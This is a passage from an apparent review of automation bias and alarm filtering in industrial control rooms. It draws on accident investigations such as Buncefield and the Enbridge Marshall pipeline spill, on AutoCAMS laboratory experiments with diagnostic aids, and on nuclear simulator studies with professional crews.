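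A stuck gauge had a similar effect at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, in December of the same year. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) describes petrol flowing into a tank at 550 cubic metres an hour. At about 3 a.m. the level reading stopped changing, though filling continued. By 5:20 a.m., when the tank should have been full, nearly 1,300 cubic metres had flowed in with no change on the gauge. An independent switch meant to stop the filling did not work, and the overflowing petrol formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The gauge had stuck repeatedly since the tank's service that August, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). A simple check for an unchanging level during filling would have caught the fault more than two hours before the tank was full.

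### Marshall, Michigan

On 25 July 2010, operators in Edmonton, Canada, were shutting down Enbridge's Line 6B, an oil pipeline in Michigan, for a planned ten-hour stop. At 5:58 p.m. the line burst near the town of Marshall. Three alarms appeared almost at once on the operator's screen. Within five minutes the leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, gave its most serious type of alarm. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next almost minute by minute.

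An analyst who interpreted the leak software's alarms attributed them to column separation, which happens when a bubble of vapour forms in a line that is not completely full. It can make volumes and pressures look wrong. The explanation was plausible during a shutdown, although the land around Marshall is fairly flat and column separation usually occurs where the elevation changes. A few minutes later the leak alarm cleared because the oil had stopped flowing. Two operators told investigators that the cleared alarm ended their concern about the low pressure at Marshall.

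The next shift's operator and one of its leaders said that nobody told them about the alarms. When the operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., new leak alarms began within eight minutes, and a second analyst again diagnosed column separation. Enbridge's rules allowed ten minutes to clear it, but the crew continued for about an hour, partly because a draft procedure allowed more time. Pressure just downstream of Marshall never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch (psi), compared with up to 486 psi before the rupture. Near the end of that hour, the operator was pumping in about 1,500 cubic metres an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only about 270 cubic metres since the restart. He told a colleague that either he had drained the line or it was leaking.

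At 6:35 a.m. a shift leader, the analyst and a supervisor discussed whether to treat the alarms as a leak or to try again. The analyst called the alarms false because column separation (vapour in the line) made the software unreliable. Once the crew assumed there was vapour, they could only interpret further leak alarms as more signs of it, rather than as evidence of a leak.

Enbridge operators restarted the line at 7:20 a.m. and pumped for another half hour. The pressure reached 4 psi. "Something about this feels wrong," the operator said just before his shift ended. A third shift reviewed the recorded pressures, noticed the sharp drop at Marshall during the original shutdown, and asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the line. He thought it unnecessary, partly because nobody had phoned to report a spill. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about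 the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but the calls did not reach Enbridge. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company worker phoned the control room to say that oil was getting into a creek, and operators began closing valves within a minute.

About 3,200 cubic metres spilled. The two restarts accounted for 81 per cent of it, so a crew that missed the first alarms could still have prevented most of the spill by recognising the rupture before pumping again.

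The software detected the leak during the shutdown and both restarts. The analysts acted as a human alarm filter. Enbridge employed them because they could combine the alarm with other information, but their verdicts also gave operators a reason to set aside their own doubts. Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, likewise found that Enbridge had repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and had not followed its approved procedures.

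### Silenced alarms

None of these five accidents happened because a rule suppressed the crucial alarm. The closest case is Marshall, where the leak alarm cleared because the flow had stopped, although the pipe was still broken. The alarm depended on the operating state, as it does in state-based suppression, and the crew took its clearing as a good sign.

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well reached Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and exploded, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited" because managers did not want false alarms waking people at night. The sensors still sent signals to the control panel, but someone on the bridge had to decide to sound the alarm by hand. Transocean, the rig's owner, defended the setting as a way to avoid alarming the whole rig over minor local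 problems. An automatic alarm might have given people more time to escape the gas, but it would not have stopped the blowout.

No official investigation published between 2020 and 2026 appears to have traced an accident at a process plant to suppressed alarms or an AI monitoring tool. This is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, because plants have not used AI tools for long and full findings can take years to appear. *Buncefield*, the official account of the underlying causes of the Buncefield explosion, came out more than five years after the event because the authorities could not publish everything earlier. To trace an accident to such a system, investigators would also need a record of the alarms it withheld and, for a language model, the exact text on the operator's screen at the time.

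### Which cases were automation bias

| Accident | Too many alarms | Silenced alarm | False indication | True alarm wrongly interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | More than 100 in the first minutes | – | Valve light | – |
| Milford Haven | 275 in 11 minutes | – | Valve shown as open | – |
| Texas City | – | – | Level and outflow readings | First high-level alarm, treated as normal |
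| Buncefield | – | – | Stuck level gauge | – |
| Marshall | – | – | – | Leak alarms, blamed on column separation |
| Deepwater Horizon | – | General alarm | – | – |

A case is automation bias in the strict sense only if the operators relied on a wrong or missing automated output when other readings were available. Three Mile Island fits this definition best. The operators accepted an indicator light driven by the control system and discounted several readings that contradicted it. However, an indicator light is a very simple kind of automation, and the alarm flood left the operators little time to think.

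Texas City partly fits the pattern of automation bias. The operator treated two silent alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong, which is how omission errors happen, and he did not compare the flows in and out. But his mistake came mainly from a faulty gauge, so advice to check the raw data instead of relying on alarms would still have misled him. He needed to compare readings that did not depend on the same instrument. The same is true of Buncefield, where the stuck reading was suspicious only to someone who knew that petrol was still flowing in.

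At Milford Haven, the operators may have trusted the valve indication too much, but nobody can separate that from the effect of 25 alarms a minute. At Marshall, the crew rejected a correct automated warning, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias. In Meyer's terms, it was a failure of compliance. The silenced alarm on Deepwater Horizon was a design decision, so it is weak evidence of how people weigh automated advice.

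### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the decisive reading stand out from the others. The Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012) recounts that NTSB chairwoman Debbie Hersman, presenting the agency's findings on Marshall, compared Enbridge's response to the Keystone Kops, the bungling policemen of silent films. But the crew had reasons for diagnosing a column separation. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that Line 6B had three column separations in the previous 12 months, and it quotes pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz, who estimated that 99 of 100 such leak alarms are false.

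Even if the chance of a leak was only 1 per cent at first, the crew should have changed its mind after an hour of pumping with almost no rise in pressure. If that result is 100 times as likely with a burst pipe as with a harmless cause, the chance of a leak rises to about 50 per cent, which is more than enough to justify keeping the line shut. The operator's remarks that night also show that he suspected a leak without the benefit of hindsight.

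The choice of cases is a more serious problem for judging filters. Nobody opens an investigation when a short alarm list helps an operator catch a fault in time, so investigations leave out these successes. The illustrative values for ordinary faults in the previous section show how much this omission can bias an assessment of filters.

| Per 1,000 faults | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Missed although the system announced them | 297 | 47.5 |
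| Missed after the system failed to announce them | 5 | 40 |
| All missed faults | 302 | 87.5 |
| Share of missed faults with no announcement | 2% | 46% |

If every missed fault led to an accident and an investigation, investigators would find a missing alarm in nearly half the accidents at plants that filter alarms and in almost none at plants that don't. Filtering would look dangerous even though it had prevented about 70 per cent of the accidents. Investigations can also make filtering look safer than it is, because they don't cover cases where a filter hides a weak signal but a later alarm prevents an accident.

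The famous alarm floods are also poor evidence about present-day filters, because they happened before the current alarm standards, in control rooms with little effective filtering. They show that an unfiltered system can fail badly, but not how often filtering would have improved the outcome.

### Rival causes

Each of these accidents had other causes that could explain much of what the operators did. The Texas City operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. BP estimated that running his three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal operation, without the extra work of a start-up. The experienced supervisor had left for a family emergency, and nobody with the same knowledge replaced him. BP had cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly a quarter in 1999 and set a target of another 25 per cent for 2005.

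Production pressure also affected instrument checks and repairs. The day before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because the unit was starting up and there was no time. BP already knew that the level gauge needed repair but had postponed the work until after the start-up. At Milford Haven, HSE criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

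Cracks and corrosion caused the pipe at Marshall to burst, and no control-room display could have prevented the rupture. The NTSB attributed the long delay in detecting it mainly to inadequate training. Other investigators were also reluctant to blame individual operators. The Kemeny Commission concluded that Three Mile Island would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but that "operator error" did not explain the fundamental causes. The CSB quoted a warning from the Columbia space shuttle investigators that replacing or retraining one person can create a false belief that the underlying problem is solved.

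These causes also interact. A tired operator is less likely to call up a second screen, and a plant that postpones repairs gives its operators more false readings to sort out. Investigators can establish that all these causes were present, but they cannot test whether a rested operator, a second person at the controls or a working gauge would have been enough by itself to prevent the Texas City explosion.

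## Laboratory experiments on simulated process control

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can give the same fault to several groups of people, vary one condition between the groups, such as whether a diagnostic aid is present, and count how many people in each group catch the fault. Much of the experimental evidence on automation bias in process control comes from one simulation, AutoCAMS, which psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have used in a series of experiments with engineering students.

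### A simulated plant that records every check

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controls keep the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges until a fault occurs, such as a blocked valve or a failed sensor. A master alarm then comes on. The operator has to identify the cause, choose the matching repair from a menu, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. If the operator chooses the wrong repair, the alarm stays on and the manual work continues.

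A decision aid called AFIRA names the cause as soon as the alarm comes on. Some versions also list the actions to take, or carry them out once the operator agrees. Meanwhile, the operator has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears at random once or twice a minute.

Tank levels, flows and trends stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then stays visible for ten seconds. The log therefore records which readings a person opened before accepting a diagnosis, and researchers can compare these with the readings needed to confirm it. Manzey and colleagues worked out that the simplest faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two test interventions in the system, because two causes looked alike. Researchers can then call a person complacent for skipping a necessary check rather than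 for missing a fault, which partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection.

Checking by clicking takes more work than glancing at a trend already on the screen, so people may check less in AutoCAMS than in a control room with good displays. But a refinery operator who has to open several screens to compare two flows has even more work to do.

### When the aid misses a fault

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied what happens when AFIRA fails to announce a fault. They recruited 24 students but excluded one who had not followed the instructions. All the students first spent four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and were told that AFIRA could fail and that they should check it. Half then practised with a version of AFIRA that failed to announce two of ten faults. After each practice run, the experimenter told them how many faults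 they had caught, so that they would not overlook these failures. For the other half, AFIRA announced and diagnosed all ten faults correctly.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly but did not announce the tenth or the thirteenth. A fault counted as missed if the student did not report it before a measurement went beyond the outer limits of its range.

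| | Only warned | Had met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The percentages for the first unannounced fault match 8 of 10 students who failed to notice it after only hearing a warning, and 2 of 11 who failed to notice it after experiencing missed faults in training. That leaves two of the 23 students unaccounted for. One student would change either figure by about ten points. Even so, if the training had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. In the formula from the theory of missed signals, the chance *m* of noticing an unannounced fault was 0.20 for the warned students and 0.82 for the trained ones. The warned students had caught up by the second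 unannounced fault, apparently because they had learned from the first what the others had learned in training.

In the two minutes before a fault, the warned students opened a reading about every four seconds, which would come to nearly 7,000 clicks in an eight-hour shift. Most of them still missed the first unannounced fault. The students with better training opened a third more readings. An operator could hardly keep up that rate for a whole shift, so these students' 82 per cent is probably close to the best achievable in a real plant.

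### Training that covers only one kind of failure

AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth fault. About 74 per cent of the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups. Training on missed faults had made the students look at the plant more often while AFIRA reported nothing, but had not made them check its diagnoses any better. Both groups opened an average of 60 per cent of the readings relevant to a diagnosis.

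Students who checked diagnoses less thoroughly were more likely to make this commission error. During the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. But the students who caught it had not looked at the plant more often during quiet periods, and those who missed unannounced faults were no more likely than others to follow wrong advice. Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which wrong diagnoses during practice made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them look at the plant more while the aid was silent.

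Training with automation failures also seems to have a narrow effect when people are tested a week later. In one experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process. Depending on the group, the automation was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults, or sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, all the participants faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they met a wrong diagnosis. The three kinds of training also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

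A plant using such training would therefore have to cover every function its software performs. Operators who have practised with a missing alarm still need practice with a wrong diagnosis and, if the software also recommends actions, with a wrong recommendation. Urging operators to stay engaged is easier but seems to achieve little. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, gave some participants instructions meant to make them more engaged and accountable. When the diagnostic aid failed for the first time, participants diagnosed and managed the fault significantly worse, and the instructions made comparatively little difference.

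### The gain from a good aid and the loss from a wrong diagnosis

Bahner and colleagues had no group that worked without AFIRA, so their experiment cannot show how many students would have misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault anyway. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues included such a group. It divided 56 students into four groups of 14, one of which always worked by hand. The other three had a version of AFIRA during the middle three of five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each block. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses.

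In the first block, before any group had the aid, AFIRA, the groups diagnosed 81 to 87 per cent of the faults correctly. With AFIRA, the figure rose to about 100 per cent, while the group without it reached 91 per cent through practice. The aided students also found the causes faster, kept the oxygen within its range for longer and reported a lower workload. AFIRA gave its first wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones.

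| Group | Misdiagnosed this fault |
|---|---|
| AFIRA names the cause | 6 of 14 |
| AFIRA also recommends actions | 7 of 14 |
| AFIRA also carries them out after approval | 5 of 14 |
| No aid | 1 of 14 |

Only 7 per cent of the students without an aid got the fault wrong, so it was not especially hard. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43 per cent) got it wrong. The differences between the three versions of AFIRA are too small to be meaningful with groups of this size.

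These figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable an aid must be to do more good than harm. If *r* is the share of faults that the aid diagnoses correctly, and people then get all of those right and 57 per cent of the rest, their overall accuracy is:

accuracy = *r* + 0.57(1 − *r*)

Accuracy with the aid exceeds the unaided 91 per cent when *r* is above 0.79. AFIRA was right 18 times in 19, which gives an accuracy of almost 98 per cent and cuts wrong diagnoses from 9 in 100 faults to just over 2. The calculation assumes that people would check a poor aid as little as a good one. They would probably check a poor one more, so the true break-even point may be lower.

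Counting errors in this way makes the aid look clearly worthwhile, but the remaining errors are all on faults that the aid gets wrong. In a plant, these are likely to be unfamiliar faults, or two faults at once, which a classifier with a fixed list of faults cannot name correctly. They may also be the faults where it matters most that operators think independently.

### Quicker approval and skipped tests

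All three versions of AFIRA gave the same diagnoses, but students whose version also carried out the repair sent the correct repair order after an average of 20.9 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds for the other aided groups. They had evidently accepted the diagnosis sooner. In the difficult cases, most of them opened the necessary readings but skipped the test interventions that would have distinguished between two possible causes.

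Checking generally became less complete as it took more work. The aided students carried out 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the most complex. Effort had the same effect in the data-labelling experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

An earlier AutoCAMS experiment, which Manzey and colleagues attribute to Lorenz and others, found that people with the most automated aid spent more time checking. That aid acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. Approving quickly saved no time, so the operator could use the interval for checking, whereas Manzey and colleagues' students could finish sooner by clicking sooner. The earlier result is hard to interpret because the groups worked under different time pressure and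 practice had strong effects, but it suggests that a mandatory pause before an automatic action might encourage checking. The pause would also delay the right action in a real upset.

The most automated version also gave students less practice at manual control. In the last block, when all the students worked by hand again, those whose aid had only named causes or recommended actions controlled the oxygen considerably better than at the start. Those whose aid had done the work for them did slightly worse than at the start. Their ability to diagnose faults had not declined, presumably because they had kept checking the aid's diagnoses.

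### Three routes to a commission error

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that AFIRA was wrong. Students who followed AFIRA spent no longer on each reading than they had for earlier faults, while those who caught the error spent much longer, as one would expect of somebody who has come across a contradiction.

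Manzey and colleagues thought these students were unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. But the students might have noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway. To find out, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. They then asked each student what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another.

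Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis, by three routes:

| Route | Needed readings opened | Could report the contradiction afterwards | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | Some | – | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | All | No | 4 |
| Discounting contrary data | All | Yes | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if AFIRA had been right. It had been much too low. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related, although the log recorded him opening both. The one student who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for ignoring it. Of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but 4 could recall every reading they had checked.

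The three routes need different remedies. Showing the necessary readings next to the diagnosis could help someone who would otherwise skip them, but it would help less for someone who opens them out of habit. That person might do better if the software asked for a prediction before showing the reading, such as what the nitrogen flow should be if the diagnosis is right. Someone who sees the contradiction and still accepts the aid's diagnosis needs a better idea of how often the aid is wrong.

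The evidence that participants looked at readings without taking them in is suggestive but limited, and it comes from only four people. They answered a questionnaire immediately after the decision, which left little time for forgetting, but their answers cannot fully distinguish a reading they never took in from one that the diagnosis later distorted in memory. The first experiment had no such questionnaire, so some of its 11 thorough checkers may have discounted what they saw.

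### One earlier failure

The second experiment also tested whether students would be more careful if they had already seen AFIRA fail. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, then either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final fault | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed the final one | 0 of 22 |
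| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20.4 per cent of students who had not experienced the earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had. One bad experience thus reduced this error much more than the warning everyone received. Reichenbach and colleagues had already published this result from the same 88 students, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

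The students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones, which does not fit the idea that each correct diagnosis makes people check a little less. Among students who had not seen a failure, fewer erred after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In both experiments the students kept opening nearly all the necessary readings. In the first, they gradually dropped only those that were useful but not essential, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness.

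After the early failure, students' ratings of their trust in AFIRA fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to their starting level. Even after their trust had recovered, these students still opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for students who had seen no failure. Surveys of operators' trust in a system could therefore be a poor guide to how well they check it.

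### Wrong advice and missing advice

Many designers have to decide whether software that is unsure of a diagnosis should give its best guess or no diagnosis at all. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two in another process-control simulation. Some participants had no aid. The rest worked through several trials with an aid that was always right until it unexpectedly failed, giving one group wrong advice and another group no advice.

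While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort. When it became unavailable, they took longer and became only modestly less accurate. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) reports an even larger effect of wrong advice in a very different task, searching a scene through an augmented-reality headset. Participants made errors in about 30 per cent of searches without a cue, but in about 92 per cent when a cue pointed to the wrong place.

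This is the reverse of the usual finding for simple alarms, where false alarms do more damage to people's use of the system than misses do. The two results are compatible because the harms occur at different times. A false alarm wastes a little time and makes people slower to respond to later alarms, whereas a wrong diagnosis does immediate harm by sending the operator to the wrong valve. Missing advice is also easier to notice than a missing alarm, because an operator who knows that something is wrong can see that the diagnosis box is empty and start looking for the cause. Without an alarm, the operator may not know that there is a fault.

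Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when its confidence is low. This supports letting a fault classifier output "unknown fault", but it would not help when the classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

### After a night without sleep

Tired people relied less on an aid in an AutoCAMS experiment, although one would expect them to rely on it more. Thirty-two students worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. AFIRA gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, so half the students saw it by day and half at night. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 who saw it at night.

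The tired students checked more carefully throughout, taking 22.7 seconds over a diagnosis instead of 19.6 and opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings instead of 92. They seem to have known they were likely to make mistakes and to have compensated for it. The extra care made the work feel like more of an effort and slowed their responses to the icon they had to click. Those with the most automated aid also had much more trouble at night when they had to go back to diagnosing faults by hand.

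The result does not transfer easily to the exhausted operator at Texas City. A student can make a special effort for one four-hour session after one sleepless night, but probably not for a month of long shifts. The Texas City operator also had no diagnosis to verify. He needed to think of comparing two flows on his own, and this experiment did not test whether tired people think of such checks.

### Small groups, short sessions and varying rates

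Each participant can encounter a first wrong diagnosis only once, so a person who has worked for eight hours or more, including training, provides only one yes-or-no result on the main question. This makes the experiments expensive and keeps the groups small. The table shows the share of students who followed AFIRA's first wrong diagnosis, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | 95% range |
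|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | 54–87% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 1 | 43% of 42 | 29–58% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 2, no earlier failure | 20% of 44 | 11–35% |
| Sleep-loss experiment, by day | 44% of 16 | 23–67% |
| Sleep-loss experiment, at night | 6% of 16 | 1–28% |

The ranges for 74 and 20 per cent do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. But these experiments used nearly the same task and interface with similar students. Training may partly explain the difference, because the students in experiment 2 had to pass a 45-minute practical test before taking part. However, the students in the sleep-loss experiment passed a similar test, and 44 per cent of those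 who received the wrong diagnosis during the day still followed it.

How students came to make the error also varied. Among those who erred, about 20 per cent had opened every necessary reading in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, compared with 61 per cent in experiment 1 and 45 per cent in experiment 2. A wrong diagnosis therefore probably misleads many people who would have managed without it, but these percentages vary too much for any one of them to be used in a plant's risk assessment.

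There appear to have been no independent replications of the AutoCAMS experiments since 2020. The closest study is a 2021 attempt by Lee and others to repeat Muir and Moray's 1996 experiment on a simulated pasteurising plant. FORRT's online catalogue of replications, in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists the attempt as failed because the patterns in the data did not match the original. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spreads to others, which conflicts with the narrow training effects in AutoCAMS. The failed replication makes that conflict less troubling, but does not confirm the AutoCAMS results.

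The participants were also students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and several of the clearest cases involved online workers with little reason to be careful. The AutoCAMS students fall between these two groups because they knew the simulated plant well but had nothing to lose if it failed. Simulator studies with real crews can test whether professionals do better.

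Students using AutoCAMS could also always discover a wrong diagnosis by opening the right readings. Operators in a real plant may not be able to, because the instruments themselves can be wrong, as the level gauges were at Texas City and Buncefield. AFIRA also gave no false alarms in these experiments, so they measure the harm when an aid misses a fault but not the benefit of a filter that removes hundreds of useless alarms.

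The short sessions are harder to allow for. Faults arrived about every seven minutes, and even in experiment 2 the longest run before a first failure was 20 correct diagnoses in two hours. Manzey and colleagues suspect that their experiments underestimate how much manual skill people lose over months and years. The experiments may also underestimate how much checking declines, because students who expect a fault within minutes have more reason to keep opening readings than operators do after hundreds of quiet night shifts.

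## Simulator studies with professional control-room crews

A full-scope simulator is a working control room connected to a computer model of a whole plant. The model runs in real time and includes the systems that operators would use in normal and abnormal conditions. Researchers can therefore give professional crews the same fault under different alarm systems or degrees of automation, much as AutoCAMS lets them do with students.

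Realism matters for alarm filtering because overload depends on how fast alarms arrive and how much the operator already knows about the process. Professionals also work with colleagues and have a full set of displays, whereas a student using AutoCAMS has to click on each hidden reading. But researchers have less control over experiments with professional crews. Crews are hard to recruit, and each crew's actions affect how a scenario unfolds. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 1998 experiment in which the degree of automation varied with the scenario, because the two are hard to separate in real work. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to calculate the degree of automation in the experiment's six scenarios from records of the automatic equipment, they could justify almost any ranking by changing the formula.

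Short sessions are a problem in simulator studies too, because a crew that arrives for a series of half-hour scenarios knows that something will soon go wrong.

### Six Finnish crews and sixteen disturbances

O'Hara, Brown and colleagues tested alarm filtering on professional crews in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000). Twelve volunteer operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland formed six crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The operators averaged about ten years of control-room experience. After a day of instruction and at least two days of practice, each crew worked through 16 scenarios at the Halden Project's simulator in Norway, which modelled a plant very like their own. The scenarios lasted 30 to 45 minutes and ranged from a simple turbine trip to a ruptured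 steam generator tube.

The researchers compared three levels of filtering:

- no filtering;
- nuisance filtering, which removed messages that only reported status and alarms that were irrelevant to the state of the plant, and delayed alarms to screen out brief fluctuations;
- nuisance and redundancy filtering, which also removed a "high" alarm once "high-high" was active, and alarms that followed from another alarm.

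Nuisance filtering cut the number of alarms to about half, and adding redundancy filtering cut it to about a quarter. Suppression hid the removed alarms unless operators called up a separate display, while dynamic prioritisation showed them on separate screens without a sound.

The study also compared three displays. One imitated an old annunciator panel, with tiles for about 1,400 alarms spread over eight screens. A mixed display kept tiles for the important alarms and put the rest in message lists. The third showed important alarms inside diagrams of the plant, with message lists as well. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers chose eight and tried the heaviest filtering only with the mixed display.

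The researchers measured performance by comparing the state of the plant with the best achievable result and by having an expert check the crew's detections and actions against a prepared list. They also froze each scenario three times, blanked the screens and asked the operators what the plant was doing.

Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and filtering had no measurable effect on the state of the plant. The expert's scores averaged 76 with the heaviest filtering, 68 with nuisance filtering and about 76 with none. If fewer alarms had helped, scores should have been lowest without filtering. O'Hara and colleagues made many comparisons and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten, so some of their significant results are probably due to chance, and the lower score with nuisance filtering may well be one of them.

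The effect of the display depended on how complex the scenario was. Crews using only tiles scored 88 in simple scenarios and 70 in complex ones, whereas crews using the mixed display scored 75 and 73. Suppression seemed to give operators better situation awareness than prioritisation early in a scenario but worse later. The suppressed alarms may have contained useful information, but the operators' performance did not suffer, and the researchers could not explain the pattern.

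The operators' preferences were much clearer than their performance.

| Option | Ranked best by | Ranked worst by |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Nuisance filtering | 2 | 0 |
| Nuisance and redundancy filtering | 10 | 0 |
| Suppression | 10 | 2 |
| Dynamic prioritisation | 2 | 10 |
| Tiles only | 2 | 6 |
| Mixed display | 8 | 2 |
| Alarms in plant diagrams | 2 | 4 |

Operators said that filtering made important alarms easier to find. They preferred suppression because the low-priority list contained little of use and someone might read it by mistake, but they did not want the software to discard alarms altogether. After a reactor trip, for example, they used the expected alarms to check that everything had happened as it should. Several worried that the heaviest filtering might remove something important, and one said he preferred it only assuming its logic was 100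 per cent correct.

### Why filtering changed so little

O'Hara and colleagues rejected the explanations that their scenarios were too easy or their measures too crude. They concluded that all the alarm systems were well designed, that the control room offered plenty of other information, and that operators changed their methods to suit the alarm system. When the message lists filled up, for instance, operators switched to the tiles. One operator stopped using the alarms as soon as he recognised the disturbance and worked from the plant diagrams instead. Colour coding also made the important alarms stand out in a crowded display.

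This explanation fits the earlier formula for detection, in which filtering adds little if crews already act on nearly every true alarm. Filtering might help more in an older control room with fewer displays, where O'Hara and colleagues suggested repeating part of the experiment.

Across all 16 scenarios, the operators identified no important information that the filters had removed. This is encouraging for these rules, but it means the experiment did not measure how crews cope with the much harder case in which a rule hides an alarm they need, for example because a pump's status flag is wrong.

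### Novices, professionals and second faults

Experiments on HALO, the Halden system that grouped alarms in a hierarchy, gave different results for novices and operators. According to O'Hara and colleagues' review, inexperienced students diagnosed some disturbances more accurately with filtered alarms, though no faster. When seven two-person crews later used the system on a running simulator, the filter removed about half the alarms but made little difference to their performance. Crews detected 81 per cent of events that came early in a scenario but only 51 per cent of those that came late, when many alarms were already active. No version of the alarm system prevented this decline.

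The students and the crews had different information, so their results don't show that filtering helps only novices. The students had looked at still pictures of alarm screens, where the alarms were almost the only information available, while the crews could watch the plant change. In the later experiment, one of the filtered versions also had a different display, so the effect of the filtering is hard to isolate.

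Two other studies in the review offer better evidence for filtering. Nine crews of three experienced operators tried a Japanese system that used plant state and cause-and-effect rules to colour alarms by priority. They identified the first fault no faster than with an ordinary system, but detected a second fault significantly faster in three of four scenarios. They seemed to focus less on the first fault when they could more easily set aside the less important alarms.

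In an American experiment with 15 licensed operators on a simpler alarm simulator, one display suppressed the alarms that normally follow a reactor or turbine trip. With this display, operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with ordinary alarm tiles. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

Both results suggest that filtering helps operators notice a second fault during an upset, provided that its alarm survives the filter.

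### The lumberjack effect

Alarm filtering automates only the early part of an operator's work. Researchers have argued for longer about software that also recommends actions or carries them out. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the findings in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, people with more automation performed better and had less work to do as long as it functioned. But they were less aware of the situation before a failure and performed worse when one happened. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

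The second half of the effect does not appear in every experiment. The three versions of AFIRA, for example, misled about equally many students.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only 4 of the 18 studies tested anyone other than students. One of the four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another used a task from an imagined future. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Only the study with controllers measured performance after a return to manual work, and that performance showed no relation to the degree of automation.

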